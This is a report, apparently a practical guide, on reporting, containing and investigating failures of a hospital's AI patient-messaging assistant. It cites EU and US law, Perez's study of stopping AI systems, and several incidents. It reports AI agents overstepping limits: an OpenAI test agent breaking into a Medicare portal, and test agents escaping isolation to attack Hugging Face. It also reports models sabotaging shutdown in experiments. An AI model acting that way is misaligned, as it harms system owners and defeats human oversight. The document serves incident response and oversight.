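Suppose it is March 2029 and the postponed duties apply. The assistant now ranks patients' messages by urgency, which makes it high-risk. At 9:10 on a Tuesday, a nurse finds that it missed the man with the tight chest, who is in hospital after a heart attack and will die on Friday. At 15:00 on Tuesday, staff discover that the same update sent 40 other patients' appointment details to the wrong people.

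| Latest time | Who reports | To whom | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, immediately | Hospital group | Vendor, then market surveillance authority | The assistant is high-risk |
| Friday, 15:00 | Hospital group | Data protection authority | The leak could put patients' rights at risk |
| Without undue delay | Hospital group | The 40 patients | The risk to them is high |
| Friday of the next week | Vendor | Market surveillance authority | The assistant is a listed high-risk system, not a medical device |
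| Friday of the next week | Vendor | Medical device authority | The assistant is a medical device |
| Friday of the next week | Model developer | AI Office | The developer follows the code, and its model contributed to the death |

In this case, the ten days run from Tuesday, when everyone learned of the heart attack. A vendor might argue that they run from the death on Friday, but it would gain at most three days and risk missing the deadline.

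Usually only one of the fourth and fifth rows applies. If the assistant is a medical device, the device authority receives the report on the death, and Article 73 requires a further report only for an infringement of fundamental rights. A vendor that hasn't settled whether its product is a device won't know which authority to contact, and has only ten days to find out. Hospitals' duties under device law also vary by country, because national rules determine whether staff are required or only encouraged to report.

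If an attacker had caused the leak, the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, could also require an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. In November 2025 the Commission proposed creating a single portal for several kinds of report and extending the deadline for reporting data breaches from 72 hours to 96. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the changes to the GDPR and NIS2 were still under negotiation in August 2026.

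In the United States, a hospital must report to the Food and Drug Administration and the manufacturer within ten working days if a medical device may have contributed to a death. After a breach of unsecured health records, it must notify the patients within 60 days. Neither rule depends on whether the product contains AI, so a hospital may have to file a report about an AI system even if nobody there thought of the event as an AI incident.

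So many recipients may receive conflicting accounts of the same incident. The vendor might tell the device authority that the assistant performed as specified while the hospital tells the market surveillance authority that it malfunctioned, and both could be honest. The group can reduce this risk by keeping one factual record, with times and versions, and building every report from it. The privacy officer could file the data breach report and the patient safety office the rest, leaving the system owner free to look for other affected patients. The group and the vendor should exchange drafts, but neither should let the other's lawyers hold up a report.

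### The Medicare portal

A case from Australia this year shows that a report can arrive late even after a company decides to send it. OpenAI was testing an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models by having it research public spending on medicine. The agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, released by the government on 23 November, to reconstruct what followed.

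The agent found a way to make the portal's server run instructions sent through its public interface. It read parts of program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the company said the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

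| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team reads the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, tells the national cyber agency and takes the portal offline | 88 |
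| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces it | 97 |
| 6 October | An OpenAI executive answers questions at a parliamentary inquiry's hearing in Sydney | 109 |

The longest delay was the 54 days before OpenAI discovered the incident. It did so only when it reviewed billions of test and training runs, and the government hadn't noticed anything either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why. A legal deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that delay unless the law also required companies to look for incidents. Looking can be expensive, and by early October OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of records for similar events.

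A deadline would have helped shorten the next 29 days. A 72-hour deadline counted from 12 August would have expired on 15 August, and a 15-day deadline on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI wrote. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the October hearing that the company had learned to inform people even with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report for the same reason. Checking first is sensible if it takes an afternoon, since a false alarm wastes the recipient's time, but a month leaves the owner of a vulnerable server unaware for too long.

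The email then sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox for security tips from the public. Services Australia's staff saw it during a daily check on a Friday afternoon and started to validate it on the Monday. After confirming the flaw, they marked its impact as "low", and the news took another four days to reach the prime minister's office. Some of the delay was OpenAI's fault for writing to a public inbox about a break-in at a government agency. But the agency could have treated a working exploit as more serious, and a law that only sets a reporting deadline for companies would not shorten the agency's part of the delay. The law should also specify a contact who answers at night and require that person to acknowledge the report.

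Some early accounts of the incident were later corrected. In September, ministers believed that the agent's contact with three other government sites had been entirely normal. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state sites. Edison, in *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable*, lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved, although OpenAI's first email said there was no evidence of that. This is a single, weak source, and the government hasn't published its review's findings, so it remains unclear whether the agent retrieved credentials. An authority that receives a first report should expect corrections and ask for them.

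### Whether OpenAI breached a duty

OpenAI probably didn't breach a duty to report its agent's intrusion, because Australia didn't require companies to report AI incidents. *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, an article in the Czech trade magazine Computertrends, says disclosure was up to the company. Australian privacy law requires notice of serious data breaches, but only those involving personal information, and OpenAI says its agent accessed none.

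The laws elsewhere don't cover the incident much better. SB 53 was in force, but nobody was injured, and nobody has shown that the agent deceived OpenAI when it got around the portal's restrictions. The EU code's five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches comes closest. It is doubtful that the limit applies to an internal model in a test, and even if it did, OpenAI would have reported to the EU, not the Australian government.

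It seems unclear whether the access itself was illegal. Australia prohibits computer intrusion, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said in September that the incident raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law. In November, Albanese avoided a direct answer, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a partly automated summary of news reports, states that the agent broke no current law. It also reports that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, which does not establish that no crime occurred. Arab 48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026), drawing on the Associated Press, treats the question as unclear. Hacking laws tend to depend on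 intent, and OpenAI maintains that nobody there intended the access.

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its rapid review. The third is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The review also suggests considering a crime of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent an AI model from doing harm. The recommendations create no duty and set no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), although some news reports describe the reporting duty as settled. The government plans to introduce its bill in 2027. Albanese didn't directly say whether the proposed rules would have covered the June incident.

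A legal deadline doesn't guarantee punctual reports. Services Australia, which handles personal information on more than 27 million people, has 30 days to assess a possible data breach. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports that auditors found the agency had processed only 27% of its confirmed breaches between July 2019 and June 2025 within the required time.

### Voluntary reports and public databases

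Since most AI failures in hospitals fall outside the mandatory schemes, other hospitals will mostly learn about them from voluntary reports. The guidance from the Joint Commission and CHAI asks American hospitals to share AI-related safety events through blinded reporting, in which the recipient removes the identities of the hospital and the patients before anyone else sees the report. Hospitals can use existing channels for this, such as patient safety organisations, which collect and analyse reports from many hospitals. Federal law generally keeps what a hospital prepares for such an organisation out of court, which matters to a hospital that expects a lawsuit from a patient's family.

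A useful blinded report would leave out the hospital's identity but name the vendor, product and version. If it also concealed the product, readers at other hospitals couldn't tell whether their own hospital uses it. Vendors may object that one hospital's careless setup will damage their reputation, and sometimes they will be right, so the report should also describe how the hospital had configured the system and which checks failed.

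Among public databases, the AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone but relies largely on news coverage, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor also gathers its cases from the news. Both are good at recording scandals but may never include a fault that makes an assistant misplace 400 appointments in a provincial town. Like pilots' reports to NASA, the entries can't show how often a product fails.

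Reports from different places are also hard to combine. In 2025 the OECD proposed 29 criteria for describing an AI incident, including when it happened, the type and severity of the harm, who suffered it, and the industry, data, model and task involved. The criteria create no duty to report, but a hospital in Brussels and one in Boston could use them to describe the same fault in the same terms, so that someone could recognise the match. According to the Commission's consultation notice, the EU aims to align its approach with this framework. The hospital group could add the OECD's fields to its own records now, leaving most of them for the patient safety office to fill in.

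Under mandatory reporting, an authority can require details that no company would volunteer, but it may keep them secret to protect trade secrets, an investigation or its own reputation. After OpenAI's email, the security chief at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. Keeping an unrepaired flaw secret for a few days is sound practice, but if the secrecy continues after the repair, other operators of similar portals learn nothing from the breach.

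The group therefore shouldn't treat one report as a substitute for another. After the date fault, it would tell the authorities whatever the law requires, send a blinded account to a safety organisation if its country has one, and ask the vendor to tell other customers which product and version are affected. If the vendor refuses, the group could reasonably submit a report to a public database after removing anything that could identify a patient.

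### The dispute over near misses

When OpenAI accessed the Medicare portal, it did little visible damage, and Albanese called the direct implications minor. A law that required reports only after death, injury or serious disruption would not have covered the incident, even though it exposed a flaw that a hostile agent could have used in the same way. Supporters of mandatory near-miss reporting can also argue that companies free to choose which near misses to report will tend to report those that make them look careful.

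The objection that officials would receive more reports than they could handle is also serious. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each send an authority three near misses a week, the number the hospital group would find worth a written report. The authority would receive 156,000 reports a year. At 20 minutes each, reading them would take 52,000 hours, or about 30 people working full time, before anyone had investigated anything. Authorities could not meet Article 73's seven-day deadline for action. Australia's professional body for technology workers raised a similar concern about the planned regulator, asking where the plan provided for capable staff.

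A further objection is that the duty would discourage hospitals from recording near misses. If the law requires the group to report every near miss in its records, with a penalty for failing to do so, a cautious manager will want fewer of them recorded. She can achieve this without hiding anything, by telling nurses to use the form only when they are sure. The group would then lose the reports from which it learns most, and the authority would receive cases that reveal very little. The number of reports would also depend more on how hospitals interpret the word "near" than on how safe they are.

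Removing the penalty would partly answer this objection. The Australian review's fourth recommendation is to explore ways of supporting timely reports of incidents and near misses, including legal protection for those who make them. It refers to existing "limited use" rules, which restrict what the country's cyber agencies may do with information that companies give them. The protection should cover the act of reporting but not the conduct reported, because otherwise a company could break into a portal, report it within a day and avoid all liability.

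It is probably best to require reports of a few kinds of near miss and make the rest voluntary. An authority could list events that are rare, easy to recognise and potentially serious: an agent that enters a system without permission, a medical system that repeatedly misses emergencies after an update, or a fault that reaches several organisations at once. Companies would have to report these within days, even if no one was harmed. For everything else, hospitals and vendors could send protected voluntary reports or quarterly totals, though totals would be less informative. Under such a list, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare incident. The hospital where the nurse deletes a bad draft about chest pain would not have to report it, unless the same thing kept happening after an update.

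The list would need regular revision, because nobody writing it in 2023 would have thought to include an agent that breaks into a statistics portal to finish its research.

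## Containing a failing system

The assistant keeps answering patients while the nurse's report goes to the system owner, the vendor and perhaps an authority, so somebody has to limit the harm before anyone knows what went wrong.

Containment means limiting the harm from a failing system before anyone knows the cause, and repair means removing the cause. The Coalition for Secure AI's response plan separates them into phases. Containment includes disabling tools, returning to an earlier model and having people check the output. Finding the root cause, correcting the model or its data and testing the result come later. The same action can belong to either phase. Withdrawing a new version is containment if the hospital group goes back to last week's version because something seems wrong, and repair if the vendor withdraws it for good after showing that it misreads dates.

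If a team waits to understand the date fault before acting, the assistant will keep misplacing appointments. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man, a government agency that advises organisations using language models, recommends stopping ongoing harm first and choosing reversible steps. A team can more easily act on weak evidence if a mistaken stop takes two minutes to undo.

### Six ways to contain the assistant

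| Option | What it stops | What it leaves running | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval of each action | Replies and bookings that nobody has checked | Reading, sorting and drafting, plus any error the checker overlooks | About a minute of staff time per message |
| Removal of one function | New errors in that function | Everything else | Clerks do that work by hand |
| Withdrawal of credentials | Access to the calendar and patient data | The model, the vendor's software and perhaps replies on the website | Anything else that uses the same account fails too |
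| Return to an earlier version | Faults that came with the update | The whole assistant, including older faults | Recent fixes, including security fixes |
| Isolation | Contact with patients and other systems | The assistant, in a closed environment where engineers can study it | No service for patients, and work to check that the environment is closed |
| Full shutdown | All new output | Tasks already waiting in other systems | No service, and possibly lost logs |

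Human approval is the mildest option and works well if enough people are on duty. The reviewer has to read the patient's message as well as the draft, because a polite reply about next week's appointment won't show that the patient reported a tight chest.

Removing one function helps only if the group knows which function is failing. When the assistant moved the man's appointment, the booking worked, and the failure was in the sorting. Without its booking function, the assistant might have told him to phone the appointments desk on Monday. The group should also test this option beforehand, because an assistant that can no longer change the calendar may still tell patients that it has done so.

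Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let software use an account. Withdrawing them is a strong measure because, as Perez explains in *The Law of Stop* (2026), a language model only produces text, and a separate program turns that text into actions such as changing a calendar entry. Without credentials, the program can't change the calendar, whatever the model writes. The calendar belongs to the hospital group, so the group can usually withdraw the credentials without the vendor. The assistant needs its own account, though, or the telephone booking desk may lose access too.

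An organisation should not rely on written instructions to stop the assistant. In experiments that Perez cites, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when the researchers had told them to allow the shutdown. The tests were contrived and don't show that such behaviour is common in practice. In the opposite failure, one agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A stop should therefore work without the assistant's cooperation, and only authorised people should be able to trigger it.

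The group can return to an earlier version only if the vendor and the developer have kept one. Perez notes that Microsoft, in its internal standard, asks developers to describe how they would roll a system back and how long the change would take to reach everyone. The group should ask its vendor how long this would take. It should also run the old version through the nightly test before patients use it, because the calendar or the vendor's instructions may have changed since.

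Isolating a system keeps it available for study. OpenAI did something like this in August 2026, when it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments, but continued developing it. Somebody has to check that such an environment is closed, since Anthropic and its contractor both mistakenly believed that theirs was.

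An attempt to shut down an AI agent completely may leave part of it running. Perez lists six places where someone can halt an agent: the model, the connections to its tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. Different companies usually control these. If the developer stops the model, the vendor's program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the vendor shuts down its server, the program can start again on another.

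The group should choose the narrowest option that covers the fault. If it doesn't know where the fault is, it should start with a broad option and restore functions as it learns more.

### Six hours or thirty minutes

The group receives about 1,000 messages a week, which averages six an hour. On the morning after it sends out appointment reminders, however, the assistant might send 60 replies an hour. Suppose an overnight update makes 5% of them faulty. The expected number of faulty replies is the hourly rate times the fault rate times the hours until someone stops the assistant:

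- After six hours: 60 × 0.05 × 6 = 18 faulty replies
- After thirty minutes: 60 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 1.5 faulty replies

The figure of 1.5 faulty replies is an average. The assistant sends 30 replies in half an hour, and the chance that all of them are correct is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. So about one time in five, staff who stop the assistant after half an hour will find no faulty replies, and someone may call the stop an overreaction.

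Delay also adds to the work of checking, because nobody knows which replies are faulty. At one minute each, rereading 360 replies takes six hours and rereading 30 takes half an hour.

Most of the delay in stopping a failing system usually comes before anyone tries to switch it off. Suppose a system sends three faulty replies an hour and takes six hours to stop. A clerk takes four hours to notice the fault, managers take an hour and three quarters to decide, and the vendor takes 15 minutes to switch the system off. An instant switch would prevent less than one faulty reply. Letting one person decide at once would prevent about five, and noticing the fault immediately would prevent 12. The monitoring thresholds that the committee sets before launch therefore matter more here than a faster switch.

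The calculation uses a steady rate of faulty replies and gives each one equal weight. But a date fault can misplace 400 appointments in one night, and one missed heart attack is worse than 17 wrong directions to the car park.

### Preserving evidence and finding what the assistant did

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making forensic copies before containment. A model may not give the same answer twice, so engineers may be unable to recreate a faulty reply and will need the original record. But containment shouldn't wait for a copy to finish while patients are still receiving faulty replies. At three faulty replies an hour, an average of half a reply would reach patients during a ten-minute copy, and six during a two-hour copy.

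The group can avoid this choice by continuously sending its logs to storage that the assistant can't alter. Otherwise, staff should first cut the assistant off from patients and the calendar, then copy the records before shutting down the servers. Perez points out that cutting the power may corrupt the logs and doesn't undo what an agent has already done elsewhere.

The Isle of Man agency recommends logging every use of a connected tool, with its target, its result and whether a person approved it, as well as every change to the assistant's permissions. If full messages are too sensitive to store, it suggests redacted copies, or a hash with details such as the time and the model. A hash is a code computed from a text, which people can later use to check whether a copy has changed. A hash can't replace the full text that the group keeps for six months, because nobody can read a patient's symptoms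 from it.

Staff then have to find out what the assistant has already done. The agency asks which conversations were involved, which records the assistant opened, which tools it used, whether any data left the organisation and whether any settings changed. At the hospital group, the calendar's own log is the best place to start, because a faulty assistant's account of its actions may be wrong. A clerk can list every appointment the assistant has made, moved or cancelled since it last passed the nightly test.

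Tasks that an assistant scheduled before it was switched off are easy to miss. If it scheduled text messages that give the wrong dates to go out at eight o'clock tomorrow, the texting service will still send them unless somebody cancels them in that service.

Reversing every change at once could do more harm. A slot that the assistant freed by mistake may now belong to another patient, and someone who has received two conflicting messages may ignore the third. Clerks should start with urgent scans and the next two days' appointments, and phone those patients.

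Perez suggests requiring a delay between an instruction and its final effect, to limit in advance what an agent can do irreversibly. The group could hold a cancelled scan slot for two hours before offering it to anyone else. That would leave a few slots empty but give staff time to notice if the patient never asked to cancel.

### Perez's four questions

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, objects to the phrase "kill switch" because it makes stopping a system sound like a purely technical problem. He argues that any arrangement for stopping a dangerous system has to answer four questions. For the assistant, the answers might be:

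| Perez's term | Question | Answer for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Technical affordances | What can people interrupt, how quickly and with what side effects? | The group can cut calendar access within minutes, but only the vendor or developer can stop the model |
| Interruption authority | Who may stop it, and over whose objection? | The system owner, the chief nurse or the manager on call, even if the vendor objects |
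| Epistemic triggers | What evidence is enough? | A missed emergency, a failed nightly test or a reasonable suspicion of danger |
| Epistemic standing | Whose knowledge counts? | That of nurses, clerks and patients as well as engineers |

He develops the questions from older machines. An escalator is the simplest case, because anyone can see the danger and press the stop button. But in February 2026, a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind people of the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone pressed the stop button within about two minutes. Two accidents can't prove the campaign worked, but the first shows that people may not use a stop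 button even when they are allowed to.

Trained professionals hesitate too. Perez cites a finding that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to go around and try again. The hospital group should therefore have its managers practise stopping the assistant, including in drills where the evidence is unclear.

In a chemical plant, a sudden stop can cause the leak it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a set order. Someone else may notice the danger first. After a refinery fire in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge of the unit order one. On a railway, a passenger can raise the alarm, but drivers and controllers have to coordinate the stop with other trains. An AI agent can present all these difficulties at once, and Perez adds that a sufficiently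 capable one might work against the people trying to stop it.

Perez's question about whose knowledge counts is the easiest for a hospital to overlook. If a clerk's report counts only after an engineer has confirmed it, a problem she is authorised to report on a Saturday may go unaddressed until an engineer is available. Perez finds that almost all AI laws and standards rely on what the regulated company knows, although hospitals and banks often see the harm first.

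### The study of 1,213 incidents

Perez used the AI Incident Database as it stood in May 2026 to find out how often anyone stops a harmful system. Of its 1,480 incidents, he set aside 80 to develop his method and excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified the incidents under the same written rules. He resolved their disagreements by a procedure he had registered beforehand, and judged the hardest cases himself.

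He found no stop in 972 of the 1,213 remaining incidents, or about 80%. The other 241 ended in these ways:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic technical cutoff | 32 |

In 340 of the 972 incidents in which the system was not stopped, a way to stop it was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but Perez attributes its absence to a lack of legal or institutional authority in 506 cases and a lack of technology in 126. For agents, however, the technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. A hospital that buys an agent should therefore check that it has the technology to stop it, as well as somebody with permission to do so.

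The 80% figure does not measure the share of failing systems that keep running, because the database collects things that went wrong, and a hospital that switches off an AI assistant before anyone gets hurt rarely makes the news. Perez also counts only stops that interrupted the harm. When a security robot ran into a child in a shopping mall, the mall withdrew its robots within days, but he classifies the incident as having no stop. Some harms, such as a car crash, are over before anybody could intervene.

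The classifications are uncertain as well. Claude and Codex agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of cases, but they agreed on whether stopping it had been feasible in only 60%. When Perez rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases they had agreed on, he changed five. The finding about missing authority is weaker still, because his rules automatically put deepfakes and similar content in that group. The study is good evidence that the public record contains few stops, but the hospital group can't use it to estimate how quickly other hospitals switch off a failing assistant.

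### What the law requires

Perez also examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI, and found binding requirements about stopping a system in seven of them. The seven are the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures on AI services, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's AI law. He counted a requirement if it let an authority order a halt, obliged a company to carry one out, or required a system to be able to halt. Only the EU Act, one of the Korean acts and the Vietnamese law cover stopping a system while it runs.

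The figure of seven out of 40 may understate how much the law covers. Perez separately counts 13 American state laws on companion chatbots, though they address much the same problem. Another nine of the 40 are technical standards or company commitments, which rarely have legal force. He also leaves out laws on existing activities that now use AI, such as driving, and does not claim to cover every country.

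The gaps he finds in the seven are more persuasive than the count. None explains how several companies should coordinate a stop, or fully sets out what they must preserve and when the system may resume. The EU Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to build in a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a "safe state", but it doesn't define that state or specify who in a hospital may press the button. The group has to settle those points in its charter and contracts.

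### One incident commander and several companies

The Coalition for Secure AI gives a sample RACI matrix for incidents. The incident commander leads the response, and the letters have the same meanings as in the hospital group's own matrix:

| Activity | Incident commander | AI engineer | Legal and compliance | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | A | R | I | I |
| Technical investigation | C | A, R | I | I |
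| Take the model offline | A | R | C | I |
| External communications | C | I | A | R |
| Write the review afterwards | A | R | C | C |

Inside one technology company, taking a model offline is simple and quick because the commander decides and an engineer does it. But suppose the commander is a hospital group's on-call manager at two o'clock on a Saturday morning, the engineer works for the vendor, and the model runs on the developer's servers. The manager can't give orders to either company.

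She can still withdraw the assistant's access to the calendar, take the message form off the website and send patients to a telephone number. She needs the vendor to stop its program, cancel pending tasks and keep the logs. The Coalition wants contracts to define these roles, and the group's contract could require the vendor's engineer on duty to carry out a listed set of stops within 15 minutes of her call. The engineer should first call her back on a known number, because otherwise anyone who could impersonate a manager could shut the assistant down.

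The contract shouldn't let the hospital's commander stop the assistant for every customer. The vendor may serve 20 other hospitals, and some may be less able to cope without the assistant. The hospital and the vendor therefore each need a commander, one to make decisions for the hospital's patients and the other for the product. The hospital's commander can contain the harm to its patients on her own if the hospital controls access to its calendar and website, but she probably can't stop the whole system.

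Voluntary cooperation is a weak substitute for such a contract. Perez describes how security companies, internet registries and service providers worked together against Conficker, a computer worm that spread from 2008. None had authority over the others, and one participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

For a hospital, the matrix also needs a column for the nurses and clerks who take over the work. It requires the commander to consult lawyers before taking the model offline, but at night it should be enough to inform them afterwards. The commander should also check that the stop worked by sending a test message and watching the calendar for ten minutes. Perez notes that none of the EU Act's notification duties requires anyone to confirm that a system has stopped.

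### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, an organisation stopped an attack by AI agents it had no control over. OpenAI was testing its models' cyber capabilities with reduced safeguards. According to Perez, who draws on OpenAI's report and an outside investigation, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software.

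Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. By Perez's account, OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. In the meantime, Hugging Face could defend only its own systems and could not prevent the agents from trying somewhere else. OpenAI could have shut the agents down, but hadn't yet recognised them as the source.

A hospital can contain a failure in the same way, before it knows the cause. If appointments start moving by themselves, staff can block changes to the calendar without first working out whether the assistant, an intruder or another company's agent is responsible. They should then warn everyone who might control the source, because blocking the calendar protects only the hospital's own patients. As with the Medicare breach, later reports corrected the first public account, which had described a single system straying from its task.

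### Stopping the assistant at night

The group's charter already allows a suspension at any hour. At three in the morning, though, the person who notices a problem will probably be a nurse in the emergency department, and she may not want to wake the manager on call over one odd reply.

The group could let everyone who handles patients or messages put the assistant on hold. It would then stop sending replies and changing appointments, and patients would see a fixed notice with a number to call if they felt unwell. The manager on call could decide whether to do more. This resembles the California refinery rule, except that staff could act themselves instead of only recommending action. That seems reasonable, because putting an appointment assistant on hold is much safer than abruptly halting a refinery.

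Some stops shouldn't wait for a person. If the nightly test produces more than three misses, the software could put the assistant on hold and then phone the manager. At the average rate, at most about 48 messages will arrive during an eight-hour night, and roughly one of them will be urgent, so somebody on the night shift has to look through the waiting messages.

### The harm of a needless stop

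Switching the assistant off can hurt patients even if it was working properly. On the busy morning, 360 messages arrive in six hours, and about seven of them are urgent at the usual rate of 2%. If the group switches the assistant off and nobody reads the queue, all seven wait. That delay could easily be worse than 18 faulty replies, most of which may concern parking or appointment times.

If a nurse does read the queue, stopping the assistant mainly takes up her time, about an hour for 60 messages. Suppose a clerk's suspicion has only a 10% chance of being right. Leaving the assistant on for another hour would then produce 0.3 faulty replies on average (10% of three), so preventing each faulty reply takes a little over three hours of a nurse's time. That is too much time if the worst result is directions to the wrong parking entrance, but well worth it if the assistant might be missing heart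 attacks. The evidence needed for a stop should therefore depend on how severe the suspected harm is.

Before a hospital turns off a suspect system that warns of deteriorating patients, nurses should begin extra rounds.

People start to ignore alarms when many of them are false. The group should record needless stops and look for patterns. If the same test caused nine of the last ten, the committee should improve it.

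### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

An operator may also lose access to a system that is working well. A shutdown can be limited to some users only if someone has built the means beforehand. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later it suspended all access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, to comply with a government order that cited national security, as Moon reported in *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The order barred only foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, but Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

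Customers had no say in the recall. The government was worried about a way around the model's safeguards but disclosed no specific finding. Anthropic complied but disagreed that a "narrow potential jailbreak" justified recalling a model with so many users, according to a statement quoted in Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?*.

Customers also had very little time. AI Central's newsletter *Grounded* reports that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and that by 9:59 p.m. requests to the two models were returning errors that pointed users to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. For a hospital in Brussels, this was between 11:21 on Friday night and 3:59 on Saturday morning. Anthropic's other models kept working, so many customers could switch to one of them, but only those who had already tested their software on Opus 4.8 could know how well it would perform.

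Fable 5 was back worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the technique. International Business Times UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* describes a 19-day outage followed by temporary limits on use, and reports Anthropic's warning that the filter might block some legitimate coding tasks. A customer that had waited out the outage would then have received a model that behaved differently. The hospital group should therefore treat a returning model as a new version and decide separately whether to restart it.

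### A fallback that works on a Saturday

Perez proposes a legal duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum of essential services when an AI system stops, such as enough capacity to triage patients. He finds no such duty in existing law on continuity of service or on AI. The hospital group can define its own minimum. For example, a nurse might check every message for signs of danger within an hour, and clerks might answer the rest within two working days.

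One nurse can just about sort 60 messages an hour if she does nothing else. If each reply takes four minutes, the group would need four clerks to keep up, and it probably won't have that many free. The two-day limit lets replies wait without delaying emergencies.

The group could also keep a second model ready and run it through the nightly test alongside the first. This would have helped with Fable 5, but it won't help if the fault is in the vendor's software, which both models would use. It also may not help if both models come from the same developer and an order covers both. The last fallback should therefore need no AI: a shared inbox, a telephone number, and a copy of the next few days' appointments that the assistant can't change.

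The group should rehearse switching the assistant off at least twice a year, including once at a weekend. The manager on call switches it off without warning the clerks, while a nurse who knows about the exercise watches the queue so that no patient comes to harm. The rehearsal will probably reveal mundane problems, such as an inbox that only one person can open or a telephone line that closes at noon on Saturdays.

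## Investigating a failure and deciding on restart

Once the assistant is on hold and a nurse is reading the queue, the hospital group can find out why a man with a tight chest got an appointment for the following week. The group could stop the assistant without an explanation, but it needs one before restarting, or another patient may get the same reply.

### Who should lead the inquiry

Each party would find some explanations of the failure more convenient than others. The vendor would rather hear that a nurse overlooked the message, while the group's managers would rather hear that the model failed. The foundation would prefer that its deadline had nothing to do with it, and the committee has a stake because it approved the assistant. These preferences can distort an inquiry even if nobody lies. An engineer who examines the model first will probably find something wrong with it and may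 stop there.

In the sample matrix from the Coalition for Secure AI, the incident commander is accountable for the post-incident review. She knows the case best, but she would be judging her own decisions and how long she took to make them. The group should instead choose an investigator who did not build, buy, approve, run or stop the assistant. For most incidents, this could be a patient safety officer from another of the four hospitals. After a death, or if the group and the vendor disagree about the cause, the investigator should come from outside the group. The vendor, the nurses and the system owner can correct factual errors in the draft, and the final report should include any remaining disagreement.

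A company that investigates itself can reach unflattering conclusions, but it also chooses which questions to answer first. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company's inquiry found evidence that training may have reinforced some of the behaviour that led to the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In its technical report, OpenAI also concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But the report concentrates on technical lessons and leaves the company's handling of such incidents to a separate internal review.

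### System, context and cognition

A useful framework for the inquiry comes from Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. It adapts methods that aviation and other industries use to trace an accident through a chain of causes, and it sorts the causes into three groups:

| Group | What it covers | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the standing instructions, and the scaffolding (the program that connects the model to users and tools) | The standing instructions, scaffolding logs, system documentation and change logs |
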